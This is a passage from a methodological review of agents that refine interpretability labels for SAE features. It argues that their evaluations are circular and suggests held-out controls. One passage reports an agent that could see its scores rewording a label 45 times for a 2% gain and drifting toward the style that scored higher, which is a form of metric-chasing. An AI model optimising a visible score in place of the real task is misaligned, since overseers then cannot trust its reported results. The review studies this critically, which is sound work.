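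We would expect only a small predictive gain even if the new labels were much better, since held-out passages seldom include the cases on which a broad label and a narrower one disagree. The score is also hard to raise by optimizing for it directly. In *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), an agent proposes new labels based on how well its earlier ones predicted a neuron's activations on existing text, without writing any test texts. Five rounds raised the average score by about 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the model and layer, which is close to SAGE's 0.07. The comparison is loose because NeuronScope labels neurons and SAGE labels SAE and transcoder features, but it suggests that SAGE's modest gain isn't a sign of poor labels.

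### Ranking the revisions against the original

In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) have a language model write 12 matching texts and 12 matched controls for each label. Their agent scores the label on seven measures, looks at the weakest scores, and proposes a revision. After up to four revisions, it ranks all the labels, including the original one-pass label.

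A revised label came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. The original competes against as many as four revisions, so if all five labels were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time. GPT-4o mini's revisions did worse than chance, Gemini's did about the same, and Claude's beat it by two features out of 60. In the largest run, with 1,500 features and GPT-4o mini, the original came first for 39% of features, while no single round of revision produced the top label for more than about 18%.

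If the agent stopped early on many features, the chance figure would be lower, for example 67% with two revisions. The results therefore don't show whether refinement helped. Comparing the original only with the last revision would have been more informative.

The generation test also has little weight in the ranking. Four of the seven measures rely on a language model's judgement, and a fifth compares the wording of the label and the texts. Only the other two, a t-test and a standardised difference between means, use the size of the activations, and they give largely the same information.

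One of the paper's own examples shows how noisy the scores are. The one-pass label for a feature described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, and it scored 0 on the standardised difference in activation between matching texts and controls. The passages that activated the feature most strongly were in informal French. Two revisions that mentioned French scored 2.53 and 2.24. But another revision, also about informal French in discussions of technology, scored −0.72, which means that the controls activated the feature more than the matching texts did. These revisions mean nearly the same thing, so most of the gap of about three standard deviations must come from the particular texts that the model wrote.

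The whole process is cheap, at about 0.6 cents per feature with GPT-4o mini. It took 13 calls and about 16,900 tokens per feature, compared with one call and 727 tokens for a one-pass label.

### DAFI's repairs

In DAFI, by Liu and colleagues, an agent revises the label according to which part of the test failed. If too few matching texts activate the feature, the agent can narrow the label to the token pattern it has observed and write new matching texts. If too many near-miss texts activate it, the agent can add exclusions and write harder near-misses. The agent continues for up to ten rounds and keeps the label from the best round.

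For example, the first label for one feature mixed the idea of something being "added" with words about supplements. After five rounds, the label covered words for adding, including "append" and "bolt on", in several languages and excluded "extra" and "supplementary". Its input score, which combines how well a label covers matching texts with how well it rejects near-misses, was 1, the maximum.

The table compares DAFI with SAGE and with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent that ran on the same model as DAFI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

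| Labels | Features | Coverage | Rejection | Input score | Tokens per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 100 | 84.6% | 72.8% | 78.3% | 0.80 million |
| DAFI, first drafts | 100 | 83.8% | 80.4% | 82.1% | – |
| DAFI, refined | 100 | 91.6% | 91.2% | 91.4% | 0.76 million |
| Claude Code, limited budget | 25 | 84.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% | 3.08 million |
| Claude Code, no limit | 25 | 97.6% | 90.7% | 94.0% | 13.30 million |

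DAFI is efficient, especially since its token count includes describing the feature's effect on the model's output, which SAGE doesn't do. Claude Code scored slightly higher without a limit but used about 17 times as many tokens.

Better refinement explains only part of DAFI's 13.1-point lead over SAGE. DAFI's first drafts already scored 3.8 points higher than SAGE's finished labels, entirely because they did better on near-misses. DAFI asks for labels with explicit exclusions, which suits a test that includes near-misses. SAGE optimised for strong activation on matching texts, so this comparison partly grades it on something it did not optimise for.

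Refinement itself added 9.3 points to DAFI's score. In the full experiment, the lower of the coverage and rejection scores rose for 88 of the 250 features and fell for one. But keeping the best round makes a fall unlikely anyway, so the rarity of falls is weak evidence that the revisions were reliable.

### Whether detection and fuzzing register the improvement

In a 2026 report on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne found no such gain. They first checked by hand the labels that Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software, gave to the first 50 features of a Gemma 2 2B SAE, and judged 19 of the labels faulty. Some were too broad or too narrow, some were wrong or unreadable, and some described inputs when the feature was better explained by its effect on the output.

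They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 tools for testing labels. The agent could write matching texts, controls, pairs that differ in one element, and texts meant to break its current label. In one case, sentences about music videos showed that a feature responds to recorded evidence and not to the word "video" in general. On features where Delphi had failed, Parkhamchuk and Payne judged some of the agent's labels clearly better. They also asked human experts to write labels, using Neuronpedia to test prompts and to see what happens when a feature's activation is changed. These are the average scores on 27 features:

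| Labels written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, in one pass | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent with testing tools | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

The agent and Delphi each had the best label for 13 features, and a two-point difference over 27 features means little. The experts' low scores are more surprising. Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that careful labels score badly because they account for weak activations, which are noisy, and because their qualifications confuse the judge. They also offer the results as weak evidence that many SAE features are too messy for any short label to score well.

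In one of their examples, a label probably scored poorly because the judge, also Claude Haiku 4.5, misapplied it. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label also covered "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase activates the feature, but it scored only 59%. Any passage that fits Delphi's label also fits the expert's. If the judge had applied the expert's label correctly, a score this low would require many passages in the sample with "thus far" or "to date" that don't activate the feature, which is very unlikely. A generator could have settled the question by writing a few sentences with those phrases to see whether they activate the feature.

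Detection also does little to reward a more precise label. In EleutherAI's version, correctly rejecting one more non-activating passage adds only 0.025 to balanced accuracy. If the extra wording makes the judge reject five more of the 50 activating passages, the score falls by 0.05, so an accurate qualification can easily lower the score overall. Fuzzing, which mostly tests whether a label names the right tokens, rewards such precision even less.

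It would help to include silent passages that closely resemble activating ones, because a label that correctly excludes "won't" could then score higher for it on existing text. Ma and colleagues use close negatives of this kind alongside their own refinement method, which builds labels from separate components and explores revisions as a tree.

Another problem was that Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent could see its detection and fuzzing scores while it worked. On one feature, it tested four theories, then made 45 attempts at rewording the label without investigating further, which gained 2%. As the researchers adjusted its instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's because that style scored higher. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both the agent and Delphi.

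### Circular evaluation

A loop that rewrites labels to improve a score will tend to raise that score whether or not the labels get better. Most of these studies report the same score as their result.

| Study | What guided the revisions | What graded the final labels | Model that wrote and tested the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | Activations on written counterexamples | Simulation on existing text | GPT-4 |
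| Han and colleagues | Activations on written texts | New written sentences; simulation on held-out text | GPT-5; the writer of the new sentences is not named |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | Seven measures | The same seven measures | The same model within each run |
| Liu and colleagues (DAFI) | Coverage and rejection on written texts | The same scores, from the best round | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne | Written texts, detection and fuzzing | Detection, fuzzing and an embedding score | Claude Haiku 4.5 |

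Repeated testing inflates a score even if the label never changes. Suppose a label's true coverage and true rejection are both 0.7, so it should miss DAFI's pass mark of 0.8. With five texts of each kind, it has a 28% chance of passing both parts in one round. If the agent writes new texts each round and stops when the label passes, the chance of passing within three rounds is 63%. DAFI does rewrite labels between rounds, and some of its 9.3-point gain is surely real, but the published scores don't show how much.

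Labels can also adapt to the generator. Refinement favours labels that get the model to write activating texts, and the easiest way to write such a label is to list words that have already worked. Part of one SAGE label for a Qwen3-4B feature lists "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", and excludes "Amsterdam" and "hamster". A generator given this label will write sentences about Armstrong and hamstrings, and the feature will probably fire. The label may be right, but the test would rarely include activating words beyond the three listed. DAFI's label about Italian words for "in the" had the same weakness. It scored a perfect 1, although the feature mostly fires on "the" in English text.

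SAGE doesn't reuse its test texts to measure generative accuracy. It uses new sentences from a generator that sees only the label. But if GPT-5 wrote those sentences too, they probably contain the same typical examples as the texts that guided the revisions. A large gain in generative accuracy with a small gain in predictive accuracy could then come from tuning labels to those examples as well as from better labels. The "can't" feature shows that at least some of the gain is real, because it doesn't activate on "won't" no matter who writes the sentence.

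Testing on new features doesn't remove the problem. DAFI stores lessons from its successful repairs, and these raised its input score on 100 features of another model, Qwen3-1.7B, from 75.3% to 80.5%. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro also wrote the tests for those features, so some of the lessons may be about how to phrase a label for DeepSeek-V4-Pro rather than about what activates features.

Two studies of related tasks come closer to a clean design. One involves MAIA, an agent that labels units in image networks. According to Atkinson and Feucht, in MAIA's evaluation a fresh copy of GPT-4 wrote 14 image prompts for each of three competing labels, and the researchers pooled all 42. For each label, another copy then chose the seven prompts that should activate the unit most and the seven that should activate it least. Pooling means that each label is also tested on prompts written for the other two,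 although every copy of GPT-4 has the same tendencies.

Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, had AI agents search for the SAE feature that best fits a given concept, such as text in Portuguese. The agents wrote their own texts to guide the search, but the researchers graded the chosen feature on a fixed set of texts the agents never saw, including close alternatives such as English text about Portuguese. The best agent's features scored 92.9 out of 100 for separating the concept from the other texts, compared with 98.9 for features chosen by experts. Tan and colleagues also found that agents often misread their own measurements. A hidden test can expose such mistakes, which an agent may repeat if it grades itself.

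Texts that match a label can't be fixed in advance, because they depend on what the final label says. But the researcher can fix the generator, its instructions and the number of texts before refinement begins. After the agent has chosen its final label, a model from a different developer should write the texts, seeing only that label and none of the examples that worked during the search. Using twenty or more texts of each kind would make the result depend less on luck. Testing the label on existing passages, including close negatives, would show whether it had become too narrow or had only adapted to generated text.

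The original label should go through the same test, and so should the best of several one-pass labels, chosen with a similar budget. The second control is needed because the success of Parkhamchuk and Payne's script shows how much selection alone can achieve. None of the five studies in the table reports all of these controls. Cost is no obstacle, since by Puri and colleagues' estimate a set of test texts costs less than 1% of the $0.39 to $1.70 that Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent spent on each feature.
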